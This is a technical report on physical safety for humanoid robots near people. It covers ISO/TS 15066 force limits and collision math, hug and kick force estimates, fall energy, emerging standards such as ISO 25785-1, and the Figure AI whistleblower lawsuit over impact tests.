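Engineers who set force and speed limits for robots near people usually start from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It describes four ways for people and industrial robots to share a workspace. The robot can stop when someone comes in, move only while a person guides it by hand, or slow down and keep its distance. Under the fourth method, power and force limiting, the robot may touch people while it moves, as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits for the body part it touches.

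In February 2025, ISO put these limits into Annex M of its revised standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) notes that the core methods and limits for contact did not change. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the European Union listed the standard on September 7, 2026, so authorities there presume that a manufacturer who follows it meets the safety requirements it covers.

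In the introduction to the new standard, ISO (2025) drops the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be collaborative. An application includes the robot, its program, whatever the robot holds and the machinery around it. An arm might meet the standard when it hands someone a sponge but not when it hands over a screwdriver at the same speed. By this reasoning, nobody can certify that a humanoid is safe to hug without specifying how it walks up, how it closes its arms and whom it hugs.

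The standard would not apply to most of the hugs and kicks in this report's cases. ISO excludes service robots, consumer products and any place open to the public. The 2016 specification also covered only industrial robots, though CSA Group's *ISO/TS 15066:2016* notes that its principles can be useful elsewhere. GentleHumanoid applies it this way, comparing its own force limits with the specification's pain limits.

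### Where the limits come from

The limits are based partly on a University of Mainz study, *Kollaborierende Roboter* (2014), in which Muttray, Melia and colleagues tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66. Of these, 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. A machine pressed a small, rounded probe against 29 places on the body with steadily increasing force, and the researchers recorded the force at which each person first felt pain. A film on the probe measured how the pressure was spread.

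Pain thresholds varied widely between people. On the pad of the index finger, the median force at which pain began was 58 newtons, but a tenth of the volunteers felt pain at 35 newtons or less and another tenth only at 102 or more. On the chewing muscle, the median was 15 newtons. Men and metalworkers had higher thresholds, while age made little difference. The 12,047 measurements left 16 minor bruises on ten people. Muttray and colleagues conclude that the onset of pain is a safe limit for slow squeezing in healthy people, but that the results don't readily apply to people who are ill.

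The other main source is a set of recommended limits from Germany's accident insurers, based on a literature survey. The limits were meant to prevent bleeding wounds, broken bones and other lasting damage, so they can be higher than the force at which pain begins.

The table shows some of the values in ISO/TS 15066, as listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

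| Body region | Force limit for sustained contact | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 10 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 35 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg |

The face limit of 65 newtons is more than four times the median pain threshold on the chewing muscle. The comparison isn't exact, because the threshold was measured with a small probe, which concentrates the force, but a robot that stays within the force limits can evidently still hurt people. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, by researchers at the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg and elsewhere, calls most of the limits preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a literature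 survey. ISO also expected the values to change, according to its 2016 specification.

Both German sources concern slow, sustained contact. Tissue tolerates more force when the contact is brief, so the specification allows at least twice as much for impacts shorter than half a second. For the chest, this raises the limit from 140 to 280 newtons.

### Turning a force limit into a speed limit

The force of an impact usually peaks before a robot can feel the contact and react. To keep the force below a limit, engineers therefore calculate how fast the robot may be moving when it touches the person.

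The specification treats the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has mass *m*R and moves at speed *v* toward a person of mass *m*H who is standing still. The spring, with stiffness *k*, represents the person's skin, muscle and other tissue. As it compresses, it slows the robot and pushes the person away. The compression is greatest when both are moving at the same speed, *v*\*. Momentum is conserved, so

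*m*R*v* = (*m*R + *m*H)*v*\*

The spring now holds the kinetic energy that the two masses have lost:

½*m*R*v*² − ½(*m*R + *m*H)*v*\*² = ½*μv*², where *μ* = *m*R*m*H / (*m*R + *m*H)

The quantity *μ* is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores energy *F*²/(2*k*). Setting this equal to ½*μv*² gives the peak force, and rearranging gives the highest safe speed:

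*F* = *v*√(*μk*), so *v*max = *F*max / √(*μk*)

Doubling the speed doubles the force, while doubling the stiffness raises it by only about 41 percent. The speed in the formula is the relative speed between the robot and the person, so the robot has to move more slowly to stay within the limit when a person is walking toward it.

A person's effective mass in a collision is often different from the mass of the body part that is hit. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kilograms, but the specification lists its effective mass as 2 kilograms because the upper arm and shoulder also resist the push. A thigh weighs about 10 kilograms but is listed as 75, the mass of the whole body, because a standing person's leg can't swing freely out of the way.

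### How much of the robot hits the person

The robot's mass is harder to determine. The specification's simple rule is to add the payload to half the mass of the robot's moving parts. This roughly fits an arm bolted to a table, since the parts near the base hardly move while the hand moves fast.

The half-mass rule ignores the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. For an arm that is a straight, uniform 6-kilogram rod turning about one end, the rule gives an effective mass of 3 kilograms. If the tip swings sideways into someone, its effective mass is a third of the rod's mass, or 2 kilograms, so the rule is stricter than necessary. But if someone runs straight into the tip, pushing along the rod toward the hinge, the rod can't turn out of the way. The effective mass is then far more than 3 kilograms, and the rule is too lenient.

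Engineers can calculate the effective mass for a real arm with a formula by the roboticist Oussama Khatib:

*m*R = 1 / (*u*ᵀ*J*(*q*)*M*(*q*)⁻¹*J*(*q*)ᵀ*u*)

Here *u* is the direction of the impact, and *M* and *J* are the same quantities a robot uses to detect touch from its joint torques. The expression in parentheses describes how easily the contact point accelerates when pushed in that direction. An unmodeled tool or load makes the result wrong, as it does in touch detection.

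### Walking into a hug

A robot that walks up to hug someone can hit their chest before the hug begins. Suppose a 35-kilogram G1 approaches an adult standing still. The adult's chest has a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimeter and an effective mass of 40 kilograms, and the limit for a brief impact is 280 newtons.

Treating the robot as an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms gives a reduced mass of 2.8 kilograms and a speed limit of 1.06 meters per second, close to an ordinary walk. But when the robot walks forward with its arm held stiffly in front, the mass of its body is behind the arm. Using half the robot's mass, 17.5 kilograms, as the effective mass gives a reduced mass of 12.2 kilograms and a speed limit of 0.51 meters per second.

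| Mass counted for the robot | Highest speed for 280 N | Peak force at 1.06 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kg (arm only) | 1.06 m/s | 280 N |
| 17.5 kg (half the robot) | 0.51 m/s | 585 N |
| 35 kg (whole robot) | 0.41 m/s | 724 N |

If the engineer programs the robot to reach a person at 1.06 meters per second and the mass behind the arm is 17.5 kilograms, the force reaches about 585 newtons, more than twice the limit. The injury would come from a wrong model of the robot's body, since the robot could perceive the person perfectly and follow its command exactly. The impact would not necessarily break a rib, because the limits are meant to prevent pain and minor injury.

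These figures are only illustrative, because the half-mass rule was made for fixed arms. All of a walking humanoid moves forward at about the same speed, so if it bumps into someone chest first, its effective mass could be close to the full 35 kilograms. But its arms may fold and its body may tip backward, which would soften the impact.

The force would peak about 35 milliseconds after contact in the 17.5-kilogram case. A policy that sends 50 commands a second could send only one or two in that time, so the robot has to slow down before it touches anyone. If the person steps forward at 0.5 meters per second, a robot moving at its limit of 0.51 meters per second would hit them with about 557 newtons. HuggieBot avoids most of this problem because its base stays still while the person walks up to it.

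The robot needs to move slowly only when it is near a person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) notes that most methods for power and force limiting assume contact is always possible, which slows the robot even when people are far away. It describes earlier work in which the robot relies on keeping its distance while people are far away and switches to force limits when they come close. A hugging robot could do the same if it can reliably measure its distance to the person.

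### Why a squeeze has a lower limit

Once the robot's arms close, a hug is quasi-static contact by ISO's definition, because the person can be clamped between the robot's arms and its chest. The hug also usually lasts longer than half a second. The limit for the person's chest is therefore 140 newtons, and the limit for brief impacts no longer applies.

The forces from the two arms add up at the chest, so two hands pulling with 70 newtons each reach the chest's limit of 140 newtons, assuming the person isn't leaning or pushing in some other direction. The back could take 210 newtons, so the chest reaches its limit first.

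By this measure, GentleHumanoid's hugs are mild, since two hands pulling with 15 newtons each would press on the chest with 30. REACT's training gives full reward for forces up to 50 newtons at each contact. At that level, two hands would produce 100 newtons, but two hands and two elbows could produce 200, which is over the limit even though each contact is fully rewarded.

A trapped person also can't recoil. When someone is free to move, part of the robot's energy goes into pushing them away, and the rest compresses their tissue. If their back is against a wall, nearly all of it compresses their tissue. In the formula, this is the same as giving the person an infinite mass, so *μ* becomes equal to the robot's mass:

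*v*max = *F*max / √(*m*R*k*)

For a 17.5-kilogram robot touching an adult's chest, the speed limit drops from 0.51 to 0.21 meters per second. Most of the drop comes from halving the force limit to 140 newtons. The person's inability to recoil matters less because an adult's torso is heavy and wouldn't recoil much anyway.

Being pinned matters far more for a hand, which has an effective mass of only 0.6 kilograms. If the same robot hits a hand pinned to a table, the peak force is about 5.5 times as high as when the hand is free. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit for trapped body parts but doesn't change the masses in its collision model. They recommend using the formula for a trapped person wherever someone could be pinned.

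### Does a G1 kick with 100 newtons?

Lim compared the G1's supposed 100-newton kick in Xinjiang to the impact of a 10-kilogram object. An object of that mass exerts its weight, 98 newtons, when it is at rest, but the force of its impact depends on its speed and how soft the target is. If it swings into an adult's stomach, the spring model gives a peak of about 283 newtons at 1 meter per second and 566 at 2.

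The same model can roughly estimate the force of a kick. The table uses the specification's stiffness of 10 newtons per millimeter and mass of 40 kilograms for an adult's abdomen. It assumes that the foot is hard and hits squarely, and that the motors add no further push during the impact. The foot's effective mass isn't known, so the table covers a range of masses.

| Effective mass of the foot | 1 m/s | 2 m/s | 4 m/s |
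|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 99 N | 198 N | 395 N |
| 2 kg | 138 N | 276 N | 552 N |
| 3 kg | 167 N | 334 N | 668 N |

A light foot would have to move at about 1 meter per second, slower than an ordinary walk, to hit with a force of 100 newtons. A spinning kick is probably much faster. If the robot turns once per second with its foot 0.6 meters from the axis, the foot moves at about 3.8 meters per second.

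The G1's motors seem strong enough to kick at 4 meters per second. A foot with an effective mass of 2 kilograms has 16 joules of kinetic energy at that speed. One joint can deliver that much energy in a turn of about 9 degrees at 100 newton-meters, the torque Futurism gives for the G1's joints. Other humanoids can kick much faster. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that the Booster T2 kicks balls at over 100 kilometers per hour. If the ball starts at rest, the foot must move at least half that fast, or about 14 meters per second.

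A G1 spinning kick could therefore plausibly hit with several hundred newtons, well over the 220 allowed for a brief impact to an adult's abdomen, but no published measurement confirms this. The kick would be weaker if it glanced off or if the knee gave way.

The model may also underestimate the force. In the model, the foot sinks 5.5 centimeters into the abdomen at 552 newtons. Real tissue usually gets stiffer as it compresses, and a small child's abdomen may not have that much room in front of the spine.

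A child's lower weight barely reduces the force of a kick. The 2-kilogram, 4-meter-per-second kick exerts 552 newtons on the 40-kilogram body and 539 newtons on a 20-kilogram one. But at the moment of greatest compression, the lighter body is moving backward almost twice as fast, so a lighter child is more likely to be knocked down.

Where the kick lands matters more. The same kick to an adult's face, which is much stiffer than the abdomen, would produce a peak force of nearly 1,300 newtons, based on the specification's values. The model is too simple to predict broken teeth, but it shows why a kick like the one in Xiangyang can do so much damage.

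### Too strict or too lenient?

Many engineers complain that the limits make robots too slow. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) calculates that, under the half-mass rule, two common factory arms, the UR10e and the KUKA iiwa, may hit the back of a hand at no more than 0.26 and 0.32 meters per second, respectively, even with the higher limit for brief impacts.

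*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the speed limit "severely conservative" for two reasons. The half-mass rule often greatly overestimates the robot's effective mass, and the specification assumes a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the person don't bounce apart, while most real collisions involve some bounce.

The objection about bouncing is weak. As Zanella and colleagues reply, the force peaks when the tissue is most compressed, before any bounce. The derivation above doesn't depend on what happens after that peak.

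The objection about mass is stronger, but it supports a more accurate calculation rather than a higher speed for every robot. In some postures, a robot's effective mass is greater than the half-mass rule assumes, so it should move more slowly than the rule allows.

Software can also make an arm behave as if it were lighter. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi use impedance control to lower the arm's effective mass in the direction of movement, which raises the permitted speed. They tested the method in simulation on a simple three-joint arm and a Franka Emika Panda. In a real impact, the motors would have to respond before the force peaked. Based on the specification's values, if a 3-kilogram arm hits a forehead, the force peaks about 5 milliseconds after contact, which leaves little time to measure it and react.

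There is also disagreement about how much the force limits should rise with contact area. Zanella and colleagues argue that the tabulated limits assume a contact area of no more than 1 square centimeter, so a robot that touches 2 square centimeters could use twice the force and arrive at twice the speed. This makes sense for local pain, since spreading the force lowers the pressure, but the limit can't keep rising in proportion to area. For a robot forearm touching 20 square centimeters of someone's chest, the same reasoning would allow 2,800 newtons of sustained force, which could crush the ribcage.

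The standard has separate limits for force and pressure, and a robot should meet both. IBF Solutions explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, while force limits usually matter for wide or padded surfaces. The edge of HuggieBot's wrist was a pressure problem, but a padded arm can still squeeze someone's chest with too much force.

### Children and older people

The limits are for working adults, because the standard covers factories and similar workplaces. This is the most serious gap for robots that hug the public. It becomes a problem when designers of robots for other settings treat the limits as safe for everyone.

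In *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, Park, Han and colleagues (2019) measured pain in actual collisions, which the Mainz study did not. They tested 15 places on the body three times each, but all 90 participants were Korean men. Since men in the Mainz study had higher pain thresholds than women, limits based only on men could be too high for many women.

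For older people, *Pressure and cold pain threshold reference values* provides data from adults who were free of pain. The researchers pressed a 1-square-centimeter probe against the wrist, shin, neck and lower back, increasing the force by 5 newtons per second. A hugging robot might touch the lower back, but the tests didn't include the chest or impacts. People with chronic pain might be more sensitive.

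Pain may also be a poor warning of injury in frail people. Using pain limits to prevent injury assumes that pain begins well before damage. Osteoporosis weakens bones without necessarily making the skin more sensitive, so a barely painful squeeze could come closer to breaking a rib than it would in someone with healthy bones. Pain measurements alone can't show how much the safety margin shrinks.

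Neither the Mainz study nor the Korean one included children, and a designer can't get a child's limit by scaling down an adult's. A child's lighter body slightly lowers the peak force of an impact, but its stiffness and tolerance may also differ from an adult's. A child's ribs bend more easily than an adult's, so a blow can injure the organs underneath without breaking a bone. An arm set for an adult's chest could also hit a child's face, where even the adult limit is less than half the chest limit.

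Injury research is of little use for predicting mild harm. Zanella and colleagues describe experiments that measured how much energy infant skull specimens absorbed before they broke. Such data can help predict a fracture, but they are little help in estimating the force at which a hug starts to hurt a living child. For now, the cautious choice is to keep the force far below the adult limits. At GentleHumanoid's lowest setting, 5 newtons per hand, a hug would press on the chest with about 10 newtons, a fourteenth of what the standard allows for an adult.

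## Standards for robots that can fall over

A robot can stay under every force limit while it hugs someone and then injure them by falling on them. Engineers call a walking humanoid dynamically stable because it has to keep correcting its balance to stay upright. Most committees that wrote safety standards for robots assumed a machine that stays put when someone switches it off.

### What an emergency stop does to a humanoid

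An emergency stop may not make a humanoid safe, because the robot can topple even with every joint braked. Prather and Keller (2025) make this point in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE. When a worker presses the emergency stop on a factory arm, by contrast, the motors lose power, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is, which engineers normally count as a safe state.

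If the motors go limp, the legs fold and the robot crumples roughly where it stood. If brakes lock the joints, it stays rigid and tips over. If the robot is hugging someone at the time, limp arms would probably let go, but its weight could come down on the person. Locked arms would stay closed and could pull the person down with the robot.

The energy of a fall depends on the robot's mass *m* and the distance *h* that its center of mass drops. For a 35-kilogram robot whose center of mass drops 0.6 meters:

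*E* = *mgh* = 35 × 9.8 × 0.6 ≈ 206 joules

This is about 13 times the energy of a 2-kilogram foot kicking at 4 meters per second. Many humanoids are heavier. Prather and Keller give an average height of 163 centimeters and weight of 66 kilograms. A robot of that weight would release about 485 joules if its center of mass dropped 0.75 meters.

A person would rarely absorb all of this energy. The robot would hit someone standing in front of it early in its fall. If a 35-kilogram robot's center of mass starts 0.65 meters above the floor and the robot has tipped 30 degrees when it hits them, its center of mass has dropped only 9 centimeters and it has gained about 30 joules. The floor, friction in the joints and the robot's own bending parts also absorb energy, and a person who is free to move recoils. The robot could still knock the person over and land on them.

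A toddler sitting where the robot's head lands would be in much more danger. If the robot topples like a uniform rod, its top reaches the floor at √(6*gh*), or about 5.9 meters per second, where *h* is the height of its center of mass, 0.6 meters. An object dropped from that height lands at 3.4 meters per second.

These idealized figures can't show how hard a particular robot's shell would hit someone. Prather and Keller propose a test in which engineers knock a robot off balance and record the impact forces, its final pose and whether it recovers. When they wrote, no standards body had published a test method specifically for humanoids.

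### Safer ways to stop

Prather and Keller sketch a scale for what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. It is an example for future committees, not a requirement. The last column of the table applies the scale to a robot with its arms around someone.

| Level | The robot's response | Likely problem during a hug |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything at once | Its weight may fall on the person |
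| 1 | Uses brakes to absorb the energy of its movement | Its arms may stay closed as it topples |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Curling up could tighten the hug |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings and moves to a safe position | It has to detect that it is holding someone |
| 4 | Always moves so that a power loss would not endanger anyone | It can hardly fall away from a person in its arms |

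In a higher version of level 3, the joints keep enough power to carry out the response after the main supply fails. A rigid robot 1.3 meters tall that starts from a lean of 5 degrees takes about a second to reach the floor. That might be enough time for it to open its arms and take a step, but only if its joints still have power.

A robot can also prepare for a fall before it loses its balance. In September 2026 the American company Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026) reports that it drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. If kneeling lowered the center of mass of the 35-kilogram robot by 25 centimeters, a fall from there would release about 120 joules instead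 of 206. But a robot can't dance while kneeling, and it would be too low to hug an adult.

Distance is the simplest protection. Prather and Keller describe a possible safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for its direction and speed. When a person enters the zone, the robot plants both feet and becomes almost motionless. For a G1, the radius would be about 1.3 meters. A hug happens inside that zone, so a robot that hugs needs some other protection.

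It is also hard to state how reliable a robot's balance must be. Engineers rate the safety functions of industrial robots by the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, which they can estimate partly from component failure rates. But a humanoid with no broken parts can still fall if someone shoves it or the floor is wet. Prather and Keller recommend learning from the engineers of self-driving cars, who also analyze dangers that arise when every part works as designed.

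### ISO 25785-1 and the missing word "humanoid"

ISO is writing a safety standard for industrial robots that can fall over, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*). It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms.

According to ISO's proposal, the new standard is needed because the existing one for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't apply to industrial sites. An American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, which ANSI lists as reaffirmed in 2026, doesn't exclude legged machines. But Prather and Keller note that it treats instability as the result of a load that is too heavy or too far from the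 base.

The title and scope of ISO 25785-1 never use the word "humanoid". ISO gives no reason there, but a likely one is that the word is hard to define, as the IEEE group found when it tried to classify robots. A definition that requires two legs, two arms and a head excludes many machines that people call humanoids, while one that accepts any human feature includes far too many. The group recommends classifying all robots by what they can do, how they behave and where they work.

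Basing a standard on balance rather than human shape makes sense for falls. A four-legged robot that collapses on someone's foot is dangerous for the same reason as a two-legged one, while a human-shaped torso on a wide wheeled base may stay upright without power. The drawback is that such a standard doesn't cover what people expect from a human shape. ISO does use the term "humanoid" in ISO/CD 26264-1, its draft standard for humanoid training data, which applies whether the robots walk or roll.

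ISO 25785-1 applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, which rules out homes, shopping malls and most shows. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. Makers will have to consider misuse that they can reasonably foresee, but only in industrial settings. A separate second part will cover how companies set up these robots for particular jobs.

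Work on the standard began in July 2025 and follows a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. In June 2026 it was a committee draft, and ISO had opened a consultation on it. It still needed a wider vote and final approval, so publication is likely around the middle of 2028. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, or by about April 2028, possibly before the standard is published.

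### Rules for homes, care and public places

ISO 13482, published in 2014, is the standard that comes closest to covering a robot that hugs. It applies to personal care robots and requires designers to minimize the risk of overturning or falling, including after a failure or foreseeable misuse. It refers to stability tests for wheelchairs. Unlike a wheelchair, a walking robot changes its base of support with every step, and Prather and Keller find that the standard doesn't address this.

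A revision extends the standard to all service robots, both personal and commercial. The draft that national members voted on, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has separate sections on power failure, instability during travel, instability while carrying loads, instability in a collision, and physical contact with people. A maker who followed it would have to address falls and contact, both of which are affected by a robot's mass. The section titles don't show whether the draft's tests suit walking robots or whether it sets limits for children. In June 2026, ISO still listed the final draft as awaiting approval.

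ISO is also drafting *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a standard common to industrial and service robots. Its scope accounts for service robot users of any age or ability, which is a better starting point for a hugging robot than limits based on healthy adult workers.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. From January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will legally bind companies that sell machinery in the EU, including those based elsewhere. They must assess the risks of a machine's intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The machine must be stable enough not to overturn, and a power failure must not create a dangerous situation. The regulation doesn't set a maximum force for a hug, but a company that sells a robot to entertain families can foresee that a child will run up to it, so it must assess that risk.

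A requirement not to overturn is hard to apply to a machine that stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. Prather and Keller argue that makers can reduce the risk of a fall but never eliminate it. A detailed standard could help makers show that they have reduced the risk enough, especially once the EU formally lists the standard as a way to comply. European bodies began adopting ISO 25785-1 in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The Serbian standards institute (ISS, 2026) links that project to the Machinery Regulation but doesn't mark it as listed by the EU. It does the same for the revision of ISO 13482 (ISS, 2025).

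In August 2026, China's industry ministry proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028 and having more than 200 companies promote and apply them. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) lists testing, safety governance, ethics and social-impact assessments among the subjects. Public comment closed on September 23. The draft is a plan for writing standards, so it doesn't yet require any maker to account for mass, force, falls or children.

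The draft's proposed unique identifier for each humanoid would help investigators. After a robot hit the streamer Westcol in Medellín, he and news reports disagreed about which model it was. The draft defines humanoids as machines that can "autonomously perform complex tasks". A regulator would have to decide whether this includes a robot that replays a dance when someone presses a button.

### What people expect from a human shape

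The children hurt at robot shows may have come close partly because a machine shaped like a person seems to have a person's awareness. A human dancer would normally notice a child and hold back a kick.

The IEEE group collected 50 survey responses from experts and laypeople. All but one respondent agreed that a robot's appearance affects how people communicate with it. Respondents most often said that a human shape makes people overestimate how well the robot moves, senses, reasons and understands emotion. They also thought it makes people feel safer near the robot than they are. A machine-like shape can make people underestimate a robot, but Prather and Keller consider this less dangerous.

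This is weak evidence about what people do. The respondents were giving opinions, many of them about other people's reactions, and the wording of one question, how a humanoid's appearance "can lead to incorrect assumptions about its capabilities", presupposes the effect. Researchers could test for the effect by fitting the same robot with a human-looking shell and a plain one, running the same routine with padded limbs at low speed, and measuring how close people stand and whether they expect it to stop for them.

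Many of the respondents themselves thought a humanoid should at least understand speech and gestures and hold a basic conversation. Others asked for less, such as "the communication capability of a dog". In separate interviews, 12 Americans who were not engineers wanted robots to recognize emotions such as fear, pain and confusion. Today's robots can fall well short of this even on simple problems. HuggieBot 3.0, for example, could not respond when someone it was squeezing tried to leave.

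Prather and Keller recommend that a robot's appearance match its abilities, though their respondents disagreed about whether looking more human makes people comfortable or uneasy. For a robot that hugs, gestures matter as much as looks. Open arms invite people to step in, so a maker should be confident that the robot can detect a person and let go. *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, from an HRI4Humanoids working group, is asking experts how robots should use touch and personal distance, which could eventually lead to rules for such gestures.

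### Which rules cover a show for children?

Suppose a museum puts on a martial-arts show like the one in Xiangyang, with children standing around the robot. An operator steers the robot and starts a preset kick.

| Rule | Status | Who has to follow it | Does it cover the show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | Companies bound by a law or contract that requires it | No, because the public is present |
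| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Nobody yet | No, for the same reason, and perhaps also because an operator steers the robot |
| ISO 13482 | 2014 edition; revision awaiting approval in June 2026 | Companies bound by a law or contract that requires it | Doubtful under the 2014 edition; probably under the revision |
| China's humanoid standards | Draft plan from August 2026 | Nobody yet | Not yet |
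| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Companies that sell machinery in the EU | It should cover a robot sold there, but it doesn't apply in China |

When the robot kicked the girl in Xiangyang in November 2025, the closest standard was the 2014 edition of ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, a category that hardly fits a martial-arts robot. General laws on negligence and public safety may still have applied to the museum and its contractor.

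Even the revised standard would control only part of the danger, because it covers the robot's design and the museum decides where the children stand. For most hazards, the 2024 draft includes a section on information for users, which a maker could use to state how far away an audience must be.

For a G1, a barrier based on the IEEE group's example would stand at least 1.3 meters beyond the farthest point its feet are meant to reach, with extra room for stumbling. In Xiangyang, the robot took two steps forward before it kicked, so the barrier would have had to allow for those steps. The operator would also need a way to stop the kick without dropping the robot on someone.

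### How detailed should the rules be?

Novanta, which makes robot parts and belongs to the group writing ISO 25785-1, wants the standard to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to achieve them, because AI-driven control is changing quickly. This is reasonable. A rule requiring brakes on every joint, for example, would suit a factory arm but could make a humanoid topple with its arms locked around someone. It might also discourage makers from developing a robot that lets go and kneels.

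The safety engineers in the IEEE group reply that vague rules don't help much either. Current standards call for avoiding instability or detecting people nearby, but don't specify how often the robot must succeed. Each maker then has to decide what counts as safe enough and prove it without an agreed test. Prather and Keller want specific, measurable requirements, including some for the controller and sensors themselves. They don't want humanoids banned in the meantime, because engineers also need experience from robots working near people.

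One standard could address both positions. It could require that a robot pushed with a given force avoid falling toward a nearby dummy in, say, 99 of 100 trials, and let the maker choose the method. This would define an outcome, as Novanta wants, and set a number that an independent laboratory can check. The trials would have to include realistic movements and a child-sized dummy, or makers could design robots that pass the test and still fall on people.

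Prather and Keller acknowledge that good results on a fixed set of tests may not carry over to a crowded room. Erikk Cass of the AI data company iMerit, whom Koetsier cites, argues that makers should also show that they learn from every failure after the robots go to work. Cass estimates that humanoid companies are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in the systems this requires. iMerit has a commercial interest in more data collection, but the argument is consistent with the case in Xiangyang, where the family could not even get the operating logs from one kick.

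## Figure's impact tests and how contact is measured

On November 21, 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the California humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company for firing him. He says he had warned executives that the robots were "powerful enough to fracture a human skull". His suit relies partly on internal impact tests, but only a few figures from them are public.

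### What Gruendel alleges

Gruendel sued Figure in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, which quotes the complaint, reports that impacts by the Figure 02 humanoid were more than twenty times the human pain threshold. According to the complaint, the robot's force was also more than twice what it takes to fracture an adult's skull.

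It isn't clear whether anyone measured that second figure. Robotics and Automation News (2025) attributes it to the tests. *The Perils of Accelerationism*, a summary of the complaint published by Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, attributes it to an estimate by Gruendel and gives ISO 15066 as the source of the pain threshold. ChatGPT wrote that summary, so it is weak evidence on either point.

Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (0.64 centimeters) deep and narrowly missing an employee. Robotics and Automation News gives the depth as three-quarters of an inch, probably by mistake, since other accounts agree on a quarter. Another robot allegedly came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. According to the complaint, Figure also canceled the certification of an emergency stop and removed a safety feature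 because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic".

Figure fired Gruendel on September 2, 2025, five weeks after a positive performance review. The law firm DDG notes that, according to the complaint, he had sent his most detailed written warnings only days before he was fired. He says the company told him the reason was a "change in business direction". After he sued, Figure said it had fired him for poor performance and called his allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in ...", in a statement that Landes prints in full in *The Steel-Door Warning*. The change of reason may help Gruendel, but employers often give a softer reason when they dismiss someone.

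By early December 2026, no trial had tested the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). News outlets have reported no ruling or counterclaim. California generally protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, so a jury could decide for or against Gruendel without deciding whether a Figure 02 can hit hard enough to break a skull.

### What the force figures leave out

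"Twenty times the pain threshold" could mean very different forces, depending on the threshold. The table uses the median from the Mainz pain study and some of the limits in ISO/TS 15066.

| Threshold | Value | Twenty times the value |
|---|---|---|
| Median onset of pain, chewing muscle | 15 N | 300 N |
| Face, sustained contact | 65 N | 1,300 N |
| Chest, sustained contact | 140 N | 2,800 N |
| Chest, brief impact | 280 N | 5,600 N |
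| Thigh, brief impact | 440 N | 8,800 N |

In experiments on cadavers with a small, flat striker, the forehead typically breaks at around 4,000 newtons or more, and the side of the head at about half that, so twice the fracture force would be at least 4,000 newtons. The two allegations can both be true only if the testers used one of the higher thresholds, if the forces were far more than twenty times a lower threshold, or if the allegations describe different impacts.

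The conclusion drawn from an impact test depends as much on the measuring device as on the threshold. If an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms hits an adult's forehead at 2 meters per second, and the head is free to move, the collision model in ISO/TS 15066 gives a peak force of about 1,030 newtons. If the same arm hits a wall-mounted steel plate at the same speed, and the plate has an assumed stiffness of 2,000 newtons per millimeter, the peak is about 4,900 newtons. Someone who mistook the force on the plate for the force on a head would conclude that the arm could break a skull.

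The gash is also hard to interpret. A refrigerator door usually has a thin steel skin over foam, so a hard corner may cut it fairly easily. If the door resisted with an average of 1,000 newtons over 0.64 centimeters, making the gash took 6.4 joules, about the energy of a 2-kilogram hand moving at 2.5 meters per second. The door may have resisted much more or much less. Engineers could estimate the energy by hitting doors of the same model with a known mass at increasing speeds until they reproduced the damage.

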